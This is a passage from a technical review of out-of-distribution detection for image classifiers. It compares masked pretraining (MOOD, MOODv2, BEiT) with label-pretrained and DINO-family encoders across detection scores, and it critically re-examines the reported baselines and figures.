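The published settings cover only MOOD's own models, so it is unclear whether the MoCo v3 encoder also had intermediate fine-tuning. If it did not, the fair comparison is with the masked encoder that had only the ID labels. That encoder was still ahead of MoCo v3 by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10, 13.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.7 on ImageNet-30, so masked pretraining did better in either case. Without the ImageNet-21k labels, however, masked pretraining did not consistently do better than classification. It was behind on CIFAR-10 (97.0% against 98.5%) and ImageNet-30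 (93.7% against 98.8%).

The masked encoder's advantage over MoCo v3 may not extend to other methods that compare views of an image. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a DINO encoder on CIFAR-100 and got 88.8% against CIFAR-10, compared with 83.7% for the masked encoder with ID labels, although DINO's network was a ViT-Base. The two groups fine-tuned differently, so the five-point gap is only a rough guide.

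The DINO experiment also gives a cleaner estimate of what labels add during pretraining, because Fort and colleagues compared networks with similar classification accuracy. DINO reached 89.0% on CIFAR-100, so they stopped fine-tuning a label-pretrained ViT-Base early, at 88.7%. The label-pretrained network still detected OOD images better, with an AUROC of 93.1%.

Based on these results, I expect a masked encoder to be a good starting point for labelled training, but the only strong evidence that it improves on training with labels alone comes from a comparison with a weak baseline.

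### The choice of score

Li and colleagues also compared several scores. Entropy, the one not yet described, is computed from the class probabilities:

$$S_{\text{entropy}}(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

It is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. GradNorm uses the size of the gradients in the classifier.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30 |
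|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.4% | 83.2% | 90.3% |
| Entropy | 98.4% | 92.2% | 88.3% |
| Energy | 98.2% | 90.8% | 85.6% |
| GradNorm | 93.9% | 62.6% | 77.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.7% | 97.0% | 98.9% |

Li and colleagues present all five scores as coming from the same masked encoder, but the softmax results probably come from a different network. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, they match the results that Tack and colleagues reported on all three OOD datasets for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Five of the seven ImageNet-30 results also match, and the other two are swapped. The 11.3-point gap between softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence about which score is better.

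Once a strong encoder has learned the ID labels, a confidence-based score can be nearly as good as Mahalanobis distance. Entropy, which uses the same probabilities as softmax confidence, was only 1.3 points behind Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10. In Fort and colleagues' experiments with a fine-tuned ViT-Base, softmax confidence separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 97.7%, compared with 98.4% for Mahalanobis distance.

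The choice of score mattered much more on ImageNet-30, where Mahalanobis distance scored 10.6 points higher than entropy. For photographs of food, Mahalanobis distance reached 96.6% and entropy 69.6%. Li and colleagues later reported in *MOODv2* that reconstruction-based pretraining narrows the differences between scores.

### Training on a single class

In one-class detection, a single class is ID and the other classes of the dataset are OOD. CIFAR-10 gives ten such tests, one with each class as ID. Every training image has the same label, so a model can't learn anything from the ID labels.

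CSI, an earlier method by Tack and colleagues, trains a ResNet-18 from scratch on images of the one class. It uses contrastive learning but treats a rotated copy of an image as a different image, so the network has to separate the originals from the rotated copies. On one-class CIFAR-10, ordinary contrastive learning had an average AUROC of 87.9%. Treating rotated copies as matches lowered this to 76.5%. The full CSI method, which also predicts the rotation, reached 94.3%.

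MOOD reached 97.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.3% for CSI. On CIFAR-100, grouped into 20 broad classes, MOOD reached 94.8% and CSI 89.6%. On ImageNet-30, MOOD reached 92.0% and CSI 91.6%. MOOD's average gain over the three is 3.0 points, although Li and colleagues report 5.7.

The small gain on ImageNet-30 is the most relevant result for judging masked training. Li and colleagues omitted intermediate fine-tuning there because the ImageNet-21k labels would have given the encoder information about the OOD classes. They kept it for the CIFAR tests, although ImageNet-21k also has labels for CIFAR classes such as cats, dogs and trucks. Without those labels, MOOD's large encoder, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, scored only 0.4 points higher than a small network trained on the ID class alone.

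In place of the ImageNet-21k labels, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on the single ID class, which raised the average on ImageNet-30 from 75.2% to 92.0%. They used label smoothing, which moves a fraction α of the target probability from the correct class to all the classes equally:

$$y_c^{\text{smooth}} = (1 - \alpha)\, y_c + \frac{\alpha}{N}$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and N is the number of classes. If N were 1, the target and the softmax output would both always be 1, and the network would learn nothing, so the classifier must have had more than one output, even though only one class was in use. With 30 outputs and α = 0.1, the target is 0.903 for the ID class and 0.003 for each of the others.

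Li and colleagues explain that the network keeps learning at perfect accuracy because smoothing keeps the loss above zero. This is incomplete, because learning depends on the gradient. The gradient at the outputs is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, so it is zero once they match, even though the loss is still about 0.64 in this example. Until then, training pushes every ID image towards the same output. That may make the ID features more alike and leave unfamiliar images further away, but the experiment does not test this.

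Some pairs of classes are also harder than the averages suggest. With cats as the ID class and dogs as the OOD class, MOOD's AUROC was 75.5%, compared with 67.0% for CSI. With trucks as ID and cars as OOD, MOOD reached 87.8% and CSI 72.3%. Over 12 hard pairs, MOOD averaged 93.9% and CSI 78.7%. Li and colleagues chose these pairs because CSI did badly on them, which favours any method with different weaknesses. The list omits two of MOOD's three worst pairs, dogs (ID) against cats (OOD) at 83.3% and birds (ID) against deer (OOD) at 83.8%.

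### Known outliers

A developer who can collect a few OOD images in advance can use them for training, which researchers call outlier exposure. In the few-shot version of Fort and colleagues, the detector has K ID classes and a handful of labelled images from O OOD classes. They train a linear classifier on the encoder's features to distinguish all K + O classes. With the sign used here, the score is the total probability of the OOD classes:

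$$S_{\text{outlier}}(x) = \sum_{c=K+1}^{K+O} p_c$$

They repeat the outliers during training to keep the classes balanced. For example, CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so with one known outlier from each CIFAR-10 class, they use each outlier 500 times.

The table compares their results with MOOD's. The first row uses Mahalanobis distance because there are no outliers to train on.

| Detector | CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 as OOD | CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD |
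|---|---|---|
| Fort and colleagues, no outliers | 96.2% | 98.5% |
| One outlier per class | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| Ten outliers per class | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| 100 outliers per class | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| MOOD, no outliers | 98.3% | 99.4% |

Li and colleagues report that MOOD outperforms detection that uses ten outliers per class, and they conclude that extra OOD samples are unnecessary. MOOD's advantage holds only when CIFAR-10 is the ID data, and the margin there is about a tenth of a point. When CIFAR-100 is the ID data, detection with just one outlier per class outperforms MOOD.

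The encoder still matters when outliers are available. Without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, Fort and colleagues' encoder reached only 88.7% with one outlier per class and 95.7% with ten. Their fine-tuned encoder scored higher than both without any outliers.

Li and colleagues object that using outliers defeats the purpose of OOD detection. The objection has some force, because the known outliers come from the same classes as the OOD test images. The results therefore do not show how well the detector would handle a class nobody anticipated. Fort and colleagues have a narrower use in mind, such as a system whose developers add each newly discovered outlier to the training data.

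*SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) uses known outliers without training a classifier. It scores an image by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the ID data minus its squared Mahalanobis distance to the outliers, so images closer to the outliers score higher. With five outliers per class, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 rose from 69.6% to 78.3%. Most of this gain depended on shrinkage of the outliers' covariance.

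### Features trained without labels

Sehwag and colleagues' basic detector uses neither labels nor outliers. They train a ResNet-50 on the ID images by contrastive learning, divide each feature vector by its length and compute the Mahalanobis distance from a single mean. The table compares it with MOOD's masked encoder before labelled training, and with a ResNet-50 that Sehwag and colleagues trained on ID labels for the same number of epochs.

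| Encoder | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked pretraining on ImageNet-21k | 62.9% | 62.2% | 42.2% |
| Contrastive training on ID images | 90.6% | 99.6% | 69.6% |
| Labelled training on ID images | 90.6% | 99.6% | 55.3% |

The contrastive encoder matched or beat the labelled one on these pairs, so features trained without labels can work well. The poor results of masked pretraining alone are for BEiT's features under one score, so they don't show how other frozen self-supervised encoders would perform.

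The comparison does not isolate the effect of contrastive learning either. The contrastive encoder was trained on the ID images, whereas the masked encoder was trained only on ImageNet-21k. Also, only the contrastive detector normalised its feature vectors.

The missing experiment would continue masked training of an encoder on the ID images, using no labels at any stage. It would test the original argument for MOOD, that a network learns the distribution of the ID data through reconstruction.

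## Comparing masked pretraining with confidence scores on ImageNet

MOOD left it unclear whether masked pretraining improves on labelled pretraining. Li and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 with MOODv2, which uses all of ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution data and applies the same scores to several encoders. Their main result is an average AUROC of 95.68%, 14.30 points higher than the best result for a network pretrained on labels. But Wang and colleagues had already reported 96.23% for a label-pretrained network with the same basic architecture, score and OOD datasets.

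### Five encoders and eight scores

All five encoders in MOODv2 are ViT-Base models that take images of 224 by 224 pixels. One was pretrained with labels, and the others are MoCo v3, DINOv2, BEiT and BEiT v2. Li and colleagues state that every encoder was pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on the labels of ImageNet-1K. The fine-tuning gives each encoder a classifier for the 1,000 ID classes, which the confidence-based scores need, but it also means that none of the results are for masked pretraining alone.

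The four OOD datasets are the ones used to test ViM: OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. The paper names nine scores but gives no results for ODIN, which slightly alters the image and rescales the logits before computing softmax confidence. The other eight include KL matching and ReAct. KL matching averages the class probabilities of the training images assigned to each class, and scores a new image by its divergence from the nearest average. ReAct caps unusually large features, here at the 99th percentile of the training features, and then computes the energy.

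The final detector combines BEiT with ViM, which adds a feature residual to the energy. BEiT v2 with ViM was almost as good, at 95.42%. DINOv2 did worst, with averages between 51.83% and 67.60%, although *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that DINOv2's features are highly effective without fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 as the ID data, using the same encoders without training them on CIFAR-10. With ViM, the label-pretrained ViT reached 99.63% and BEiT reached 99.98%, leaving little room for a better encoder. The test may be easy because of differences in sharpness rather than class, since CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and look blurred when enlarged, whereas the OOD images come from larger photographs. Softmax confidence was close to useless, at 52.25% for the label-pretrained ViT and 59.68% for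 BEiT, because the classifier's logits were for ImageNet classes.

In the one-class tests on CIFAR-10, MOODv2 averaged 98.20%, compared with 97.83% for MOOD. The gain is small, but MOODv2 takes much less work to set up because it does not need a separately fine-tuned encoder for each class.

### Separating the encoder from the score

MOODv2 differs from a softmax baseline in both its encoder and its score. The table shows the effect of each change separately, measured by average AUROC over the four OOD datasets.

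| Encoder | Softmax confidence | ViM |
|---|---|---|
| Label-pretrained ViT | 76.77% | 77.65% |
| BEiT | 89.00% | 95.68% |

Changing both the encoder and the score adds 18.9 points. Switching to BEiT adds 12.2 points with the original score and 18.0 with ViM, so most of the gain in this experiment comes with the encoder. Switching to ViM adds 6.7 points on BEiT but only 0.9 on the label-pretrained ViT, where it also raised the FPR95 from 68.30% to 76.40%.

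The headline gain of 14.30 points compares BEiT's best score with the label-pretrained ViT's best score, which was Mahalanobis distance at 81.38%. It is not the difference between any two cells in this table. Using each encoder's best score is reasonable for measuring what each can achieve, but choosing that score requires OOD test results. With Mahalanobis distance on both encoders, the gain is 13.0 points.

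MOODv2's reported improvement of 2.17 points over MOOD on ImageNet also reflects changes to both the encoder and the score, since the 93.51% given for MOOD is the same as the result for BEiT v2 with Mahalanobis distance. With BEiT as the encoder, replacing Mahalanobis distance with ViM adds 1.3 points.

### A stronger supervised baseline

The ViM study provides a check on the label-pretrained ViT. Wang and colleagues used the officially released ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, the same training that Li and colleagues describe for their ViT. They also tested DeiT, a vision transformer of the same size trained only on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the average AUROC for each score, with the first two columns of results from MOODv2 and the last two from the ViM study.

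| Score | ViT in MOODv2 | BEiT in MOODv2 | ViT in ViM study | DeiT in ViM study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.77% | 89.00% | 89.40% | 79.48% |
| Maximum logit | 75.37% | 89.83% | 94.57% | 76.79% |
| Energy | 65.85% | 89.85% | 94.90% | 72.80% |
| KL matching | 80.28% | 89.93% | 90.89% | 83.49% |
| ReAct | 74.34% | 90.64% | 95.11% | 77.37% |
| Residual | 74.86% | 94.88% | 92.93% | 84.15% |
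| Mahalanobis | 81.38% | 94.39% | 96.02% | 85.03% |
| ViM | 77.65% | 95.68% | 96.23% | 85.25% |
| Average | 75.81% | 91.77% | 93.76% | 80.55% |

Li and colleagues report that BEiT's average over the eight scores is 15.96 points higher than that of their label-pretrained ViT. But BEiT's average is 2.0 points lower than that of the ViT in the ViM study. That ViT did better than BEiT on seven of the eight scores, and when each network used its best score, it beat BEiT by about half a point.

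The results for the individual OOD datasets are similar. With ViM, BEiT was slightly ahead on iNaturalist (99.59% against 99.41%) but behind on OpenImage-O, Textures and ImageNet-O, by at most 1.1 points. Its average FPR95 was 20.22%, compared with 18.07% for the ViT in the ViM study.

These differences are too small to show that labelled pretraining is better. Each result comes from a single network, and the two studies may have used different image sizes. Wang and colleagues list an input size of 224 pixels for DeiT but none for their ViT, and a higher resolution might have helped the ViT.

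Confidence-based scores look much stronger on the better baseline, the ViT. In the ViM study, energy alone reached an AUROC of 94.90% on this network, with an FPR95 of 22.43%. That AUROC is within a point of MOODv2's, and energy requires no description of the training features. On BEiT, energy reached an AUROC of only 89.85%. Adding the feature residual to the energy raised AUROC by 5.8 points on BEiT but only 1.3 on the ViT, so a developer who uses a BEiT encoder has more reason to choose a feature-based score.

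BEiT's one clear advantage in the table was its residual score, which was 1.95 points higher than the ViT's in the ViM study. BEiT v2 also beat the ViT on this score. Masked pretraining may make unfamiliar images stand out more in the directions where ID features vary little, but two networks are too few to establish this.

The stronger baseline also weakens the claim that masked pretraining narrows the gap between simple and complex scores. The best and worst of the eight scores differ by 15.5 points on the label-pretrained ViT in MOODv2 and by 6.7 points on BEiT, but by only 6.8 points on the ViT in the ViM study. Li and colleagues also point to a standard deviation of 0.01 points among BEiT's logit-based scores, compared with 4.76 for their label-pretrained ViT. There are only two such scores, maximum logit and energy, and they differ by a third of a point on the ViT in the ViM study.

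### Why the two baselines differ

Two networks with the same description should not differ by 18.6 points on the same test. The most likely explanation is that the label-pretrained ViT in MOODv2 was a different checkpoint, perhaps one trained only on ImageNet-1K. On every score, its results are closer to DeiT's than to those of the ViT in the ViM study. Energy does worse than softmax confidence on both DeiT and the MOODv2 ViT, but 5.5 points better on the ViT in the ViM study. Wang and colleagues attribute the good results of their ViT and another transformer, Swin, to pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

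This is still a guess, because errors in preparing the images or extracting the features could also have lowered the results. Li and colleagues released demonstration code that includes the names of ready-made checkpoints for BEiT and BEiT v2, but not for the label-pretrained ViT.

It is also unclear how the BEiT checkpoint was trained. Its file name shows that it was fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, but not whether it was also trained on ImageNet-21k labels, the intermediate stage in MOOD. The paper is inconsistent about this, since its text describes fine-tuning on the ID dataset, while its algorithm fine-tunes the encoder on the labels of the pretraining dataset. If BEiT was trained on ImageNet-21k labels and the label-pretrained ViT was not, those labels could explain much of the 14.30 points. They accounted for nearly all of MOOD's improvement on ImageNet-30.

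With ViM, BEiT is 10.4 points ahead of DeiT, but BEiT also had the advantages of ImageNet-21k labels and many more training images. To isolate the effect of masked pretraining, an experiment would need to compare two networks with the same architecture, image size, labelled data and fine-tuning, only one of which had a masked stage first.

### The effect of the training recipe

Even with the same dataset and architecture, a comparison would not be fully controlled if the fine-tuning recipes differed. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested the effect of the training recipe using 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The recipes included data augmentation, contrastive learning, longer or improved training schedules, and adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. They ran 21 scores on every network, with eight OOD datasets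 in four categories: near, far, extreme (such as handwritten digits) and synthetic.

Classification accuracy again predicted detection performance poorly. Among networks with accuracy up to that of the original ResNet-50 recipe (76.19%), more accurate networks tended to detect OOD images better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08, too weak to be useful for choosing a network. The networks below 76.19% were mostly adversarially trained, so the positive correlation among them may be specific to that kind of training.

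More importantly, the best score depended on the recipe. Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which divides the differences in AUROC among their possible causes. The category of OOD data accounted for 34.22% of the variance, and the combination of network and score accounted for 21.05%, far more than either the network or the score did separately. When they left out the near-OOD data, on which most scores struggled, the combination's share rose to 33.4%.

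Some modern training recipes use MixUp, which blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Krumpl and colleagues found that such strong regularisation compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD images overlap more. This could hurt energy and maximum logit, which depend on the absolute size of the logits. The standard DeiT recipe also uses MixUp and CutMix, which may be why energy did worse than softmax confidence on DeiT. It would also explain why a poor energy result on one label-pretrained network is weak evidence about label-pretrained networks in general.

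No score was best throughout. SCALE, which rescales a network's activations before computing the energy, had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, but its results varied considerably between recipes. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, had an average rank of 6.54 but was more consistent. Its AUROC was on average only 1.74 points lower on the other networks than on the original ResNet-50. These ranks may favour scores with adjustable settings, because the settings were chosen using both ID and OOD validation images. A developer without OOD images could not choose them this way.

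For networks trained with strong regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis distance. Their main results cover only ResNet-50, although a preliminary experiment with vision transformers supported the same conclusions.

### The effect of the representation

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also varied the architecture, running 22 scores on both a convolutional network (VGG-13) and a fine-tuned vision transformer. The in-distribution data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They grouped scores whose ranks were statistically indistinguishable, because small differences between leading scores may be due to chance.

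The best type of score differed between the two networks. On VGG-13, energy and maximum logit most consistently performed best for near-OOD images. On the vision transformer, reconstruction scores did best for mid-OOD images. One of these, based on a nonlinear form of principal component analysis, was among the best scores for three of the four ID datasets. The residual and ViM were among the best for far-OOD images.

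The two networks also arranged their features differently. In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class often gather tightly around their mean, and the class means line up with the classifier's weights, a pattern called neural collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured a mismatch between the class means and the weights of 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and 0.85 to 1.27 for the vision transformers, where zero is perfect alignment.

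This may explain why feature-based scores help some networks more than others, since a residual adds most when the features vary in ways the classifier's weights do not capture. ViM's larger gain on BEiT than on the ViT in the ViM study would fit this explanation, but neither study measured neural collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's benchmark does not test it for masked encoders either, because it excludes masked-image pretraining.

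In their additional tests on 47 ImageNet models, Mahalanobis++, which scales every feature vector to the same length, was the best score in 34% of cases, compared with 6% for the ordinary Mahalanobis score. MOODv2 and the ViM study used only the ordinary version, so scaling the vectors this way might improve their Mahalanobis results.

The same experiments show that neural collapse alone is of limited use for choosing a score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used it to predict shortlists of scores. These were useful for a second convolutional network, but for the ImageNet models and fine-tuned vision transformers they were about as good as random shortlists of the same length. A developer who uses a masked encoder would still need to test several scores on realistic OOD images.

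### What an FPR95 of 20% means in use

Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are OOD. At MOODv2's FPR95 of 20.22%, it rejects about 80 of the OOD images and 495 ID images. Only about one in seven of the 575 rejected images is OOD.

The next table repeats the calculation for other detectors.

| Detector | FPR95 | OOD images caught | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, ViT in MOODv2 | 68.30% | 32 | 6% |
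| Softmax confidence, ViT in ViM study | 41.65% | 58 | 11% |
| Energy, ViT in ViM study | 22.43% | 78 | 14% |
| ViM, BEiT in MOODv2 | 20.22% | 80 | 14% |
| ViM, ViT in ViM study | 18.07% | 82 | 14% |
| A detector that catches every OOD image | 0% | 100 | 17% |

Even with the perfect detector in the last row, only about one in six flagged images would be OOD, because the threshold would still reject 495 ID images. A better encoder can lead to fewer missed OOD images, but it can't greatly increase that share at this threshold.

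The share also depends heavily on how common OOD images are. If π is the proportion of OOD images and F is the FPR95 written as a fraction, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{\pi(1-F)}{\pi(1-F) + 0.05(1-\pi)}$$

With F = 0.2022, 64% of flagged images are OOD if one image in ten is OOD overall, but only 1.6% are if the overall rate is one in a thousand. The same detector could therefore be useful for sorting a messy collection of photographs but impractical for monitoring a system where unfamiliar images are rare.

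MOODv2's FPR95 also depended on the source of the OOD images: it was 1.83% on iNaturalist and 40.80% on ImageNet-O. At those rates, the system would catch about 98 of the 100 unfamiliar images if they resembled iNaturalist's, but about 59 if they resembled ImageNet-O's. The average of 20.22% weights the four datasets equally, and a particular system may encounter a different mix.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms. If the system accepted 99% of ID images, it would reject 99 of them instead of 495. It would also miss more OOD images, but FPR95 does not measure how many. If it still caught 80, 45% of its alarms would be correct. It would probably catch fewer, which would make that percentage lower. A developer who needs few false alarms should measure detection at the threshold they intend to use.

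Some false alarms may still be useful because they stop the system from acting on a wrong classification. How often they do depends on the score. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well three scores separate correctly classified ID images from misclassified ones. Softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 84.75%, nearest neighbours 63.15% and GRAM 50.03%, which is about the same as guessing.

Softmax confidence is sensitive to classification errors, which also makes OOD detection harder. Its AUROC was 90.72% for separating OOD images from correctly classified ID images, but only 67.70% for separating them from misclassified ones. Nearest neighbours achieved 89.13% and 83.96% on the same comparisons.

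The ViT in the ViM study classifies 85.43% of ImageNet test images correctly. If its detector rejected ID images regardless of whether the classifier was right, about 72 of the 495 false alarms would be misclassified images. Softmax confidence would probably catch more misclassified images, so a system might reasonably use it alongside a feature-based score.

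## Using self-supervised features without fine-tuning

Self-supervised features can be useful without labelled training. MOOD was close to guessing on ImageNet-30 after masked pretraining alone, but frozen features, which come from a pretrained encoder with no further training, work much better when the encoder is DINOv2 or its successor, DINOv3. Using frozen features also takes less compute, since one encoder can serve any number of in-distribution datasets.

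### Six frozen encoders on ImageNet

In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao and colleagues tested six pretrained ViT-Base encoders without changing them. They used DINO, DINOv2 and MAE, along with three encoders trained to match images with text, OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. ImageNet-1K was the ID dataset, and the main OOD sets were iNaturalist, Textures and the scene datasets Places and SUN. The researchers used the nearest-neighbour score for DINO, DINOv2 and MAE, and reported the best of four scores for the image-text encoders.

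DINOv2 did best by a wide margin, with an average FPR95 of 29.27%, compared with 54.23% for SigLIP. The paper gives MAE's results only in a chart, which shows its rank but makes precise comparison difficult. The table compares DINOv2 with a network pretrained on ImageNet-1K labels, using nearest neighbours for both.

| OOD dataset | FPR95, frozen DINOv2 | FPR95, label-pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
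| iNaturalist | 3.01% | 7.30% |
| Places | 42.78% | 48.40% |
| SUN | 35.96% | 56.46% |
| Textures | 35.30% | 39.91% |
| Average | 29.27% | 38.02% |

The average covers a wide range of results. DINOv2 missed 3% of the unfamiliar species but 43% of the images from Places. Its nine-point lead may be partly due to another weak baseline, because the label-pretrained network classified only 75.08% of ImageNet test images correctly, about ten points lower than the ViT in the ViM study.

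Zhao and colleagues describe frozen DINOv2 as comparable to NegPrompt, which learns text prompts for CLIP from in-distribution images. NegPrompt's average FPR95 was 23.01%, so "comparable" is generous to DINOv2, though DINOv2's nearest-neighbour score needs no labels.

They also report an average FPR95 of 8.9% for DINOv2 and 77.17% for SigLIP on two harder sets, ImageNet-O and NINCO, whose images closely resemble ImageNet's classes. The 8.9% appears in the text, but no table breaks it down by dataset. It is odd that DINOv2 would miss far fewer images on the harder sets than on the easier ones.

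The reported FPR95 of 8.9% is also surprisingly low compared with other results. A detector with that FPR95 rejects 91.1% of OOD images while accepting 95% of ID images, so its AUROC must be at least 0.95 × 0.911, or 86.5%. Barkley and colleagues got only 80.0% on NINCO with a DINOv3 encoder of the same size. They used a different score and only 200 ImageNet classes as ID data, so the two results do not contradict each other, but the 8.9% needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

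A second experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives firmer evidence on near-OOD images, using 1,000 random classes from OpenImages, a large photograph collection, as ID data. With nearest neighbours, frozen DINOv2 had an FPR95 of 8.16% on another 1,000 random classes and 17.23% on classes closely related to the ID ones. On the related classes, the best CLIP-based method had an FPR95 of 29.87% and the label-pretrained network 33.24%.

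### The effect of fine-tuning DINOv2

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet's labels. With nearest neighbours, FPR95 rose from 3.01% to 5.67% on iNaturalist and by less than half a point on both scene collections, but fell from 35.30% to 28.04% on Textures. The average across these four main OOD sets improved slightly, to 28.34%. These results show almost no overall change, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that simple fine-tuning degrades detection.

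The confidence-based scores support their conclusion better. The table gives the average AUROC over the four sets.

| Score | Frozen DINOv2 | Fine-tuned DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.4% | 87.3% |
| Maximum logit | 89.1% | 84.7% |
| Energy | 86.8% | 82.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 92.4% | 92.2% |

The paper reports an average of 92.67% for nearest neighbours on frozen features, but its four individual results average 92.4%. Fine-tuning raised classification accuracy from 81.70% to about 86%, but the fine-tuned classifier's confidence scores were less useful.

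Zhao and colleagues improved detection with a more elaborate method. They replaced the encoder's last block with several copies, called experts, and trained each on a group of related classes. A small routing layer sends each image to one expert. They also trained on blended images, with milder blending for classes the network already recognised well. Together, these changes reduced the average FPR95 from 29.27% to 17.01%.

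Blending helped only when combined with a penalty that kept the feature vectors from growing longer. Without the penalty, it gave 30.43%, slightly worse than no fine-tuning. This fits Müller and Hein's finding that variation in feature length can disrupt distance-based detection.

### DINOv3 and the effect of model size

Barkley and colleagues tested three generations of DINO with the label-free Mahalanobis distance, which uses a single mean and covariance for all the ID features. In their nine small-image tests, the ID data was CIFAR-10, SVHN or the face dataset CelebA, and the OOD data came from other datasets. They first reduced all the images to 32 by 32 pixels so that a detector could not succeed through differences in sharpness alone.

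The table gives AUROC for the two hardest pairs and the average over all nine. The label-pretrained ViT learned from ImageNet labels.

| Frozen encoder | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ViT-Base | 76.1% | 89.5% | 96.1% |
| DINOv2, ViT-Base | 82.9% | 95.2% | 97.5% |
| DINOv3, ViT-Small | 99.7% | 86.4% | 98.4% |
| DINOv3, ViT-Base | 99.0% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
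| DINOv3, ViT-Large | 98.3% | 97.0% | 99.4% |
| Label-pretrained ViT-Base | 94.2% | 86.9% | 97.8% |

The label-pretrained average is recalculated from the individual results, which do not match the printed 98.9%. Every encoder reached at least 99.6% on the other seven pairs, so the averages mostly reflect the two pairs shown. The averages also hide that DINOv3 did much better than DINOv2 on house numbers but, at the same size, did worse on CIFAR-100.

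DINOv2's weak result on house numbers depended on which dataset was ID. When SVHN was the ID data and CIFAR-10 the OOD data, its AUROC was 100%. One possible reason is that house numbers vary much less than CIFAR-10 photographs, so their features can fall within the broad spread of CIFAR-10 features, where a detector that uses a single mean and covariance would miss them.

However, a more flexible score did not solve the problem. ReSCOPED, which Barkley and colleagues introduce in the same paper, trains a small diffusion model on the ID features to estimate the gradient s(z) of their log-density. It then computes

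$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z) \rVert^2}{-\operatorname{tr}\left(\nabla s(z)\right)}$$

and flags values of T that are rare among ID images. For a standard Gaussian with d features, s(z) = −z and T is the squared length of z divided by d. Typical points have a value near 1. A point exactly at the mean has a value of 0, so ReSCOPED can flag it even though its Mahalanobis distance is the lowest possible. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, ReSCOPED reached only 69.8% with DINOv2.

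Model size had a clearer effect on near-OOD detection with ImageNet. With 200 ImageNet classes as ID data, the Mahalanobis AUROC on NINCO was 70.0% for the small DINOv3, 80.0% for the base model and 90.8% for the large model. On SSB-hard, another set of classes similar to ImageNet's, it was 71.4%, 79.5% and 86.5%. Even with the large model, the scores for familiar and unfamiliar classes overlapped considerably.

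The choice between the two scores mattered less as the encoder grew. Averaged over NINCO and SSB-hard, Mahalanobis distance was ahead by 9.3 points with the small encoder and behind by 3.7 with the base one, but the two scores differed by half a point with the large one. In an example with the CIFAR datasets, Barkley and colleagues found that larger encoders spread the ID features more widely but moved the OOD features even further out. With a large encoder, a single mean and covariance may be enough.

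### Linear probing and MAE's weakness

MAE's low linear-probe accuracy helps explain why its frozen features are poor for detection. The probe trains only a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each class:

$$f_k = w_k^{\top} z + b_k$$

With 768 features and 1,000 classes, a linear probe has 769,000 parameters to train, compared with about 86 million in the encoder. The probe is accurate only if flat boundaries can separate the classes in the frozen features.

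Features can contain enough information to identify the classes even when no linear boundary separates them. Suppose class A has images at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while class B has images at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The product of the two features is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, but no straight line separates the classes. Both class means are at (0, 0), so images from an unfamiliar class located there would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero.

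MAE seems to have a milder version of this problem, since retraining only its last block made much more of the class information usable. The problem may come from MAE's training loss. MAE has to predict the hidden pixels, so its features need to record colour, lighting and layout. Two photographs of the same kind of dog may lie far apart because one was taken on grass and the other on snow. DINO, by contrast, has to give two crops of an image the same output, which discourages features that depend on position, scale or colour. This explanation is an inference, and no experiment described here separates the effect of the loss from other causes.

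Masking itself is probably not the cause, because DINOv2 is also trained with a masked loss, alongside a whole-image loss. Zhao and colleagues attribute DINOv2's good detection results to combining the two losses, with the masked loss capturing detail and the whole-image loss separating different images.

High probe accuracy does not guarantee good detection either, because the probe uses labels to learn which features matter. Suppose an unfamiliar class lies 2 units from the nearest known class along one feature, and the known class has a standard deviation of 0.2 along that feature. Another 100 features, each with a variance of 1, record unrelated details. A probe can give them no weight, but Euclidean distance includes them all. They contribute about 200 to the squared distance between two random images, with a standard deviation of 28, while the 2-unit gap adds only 4.

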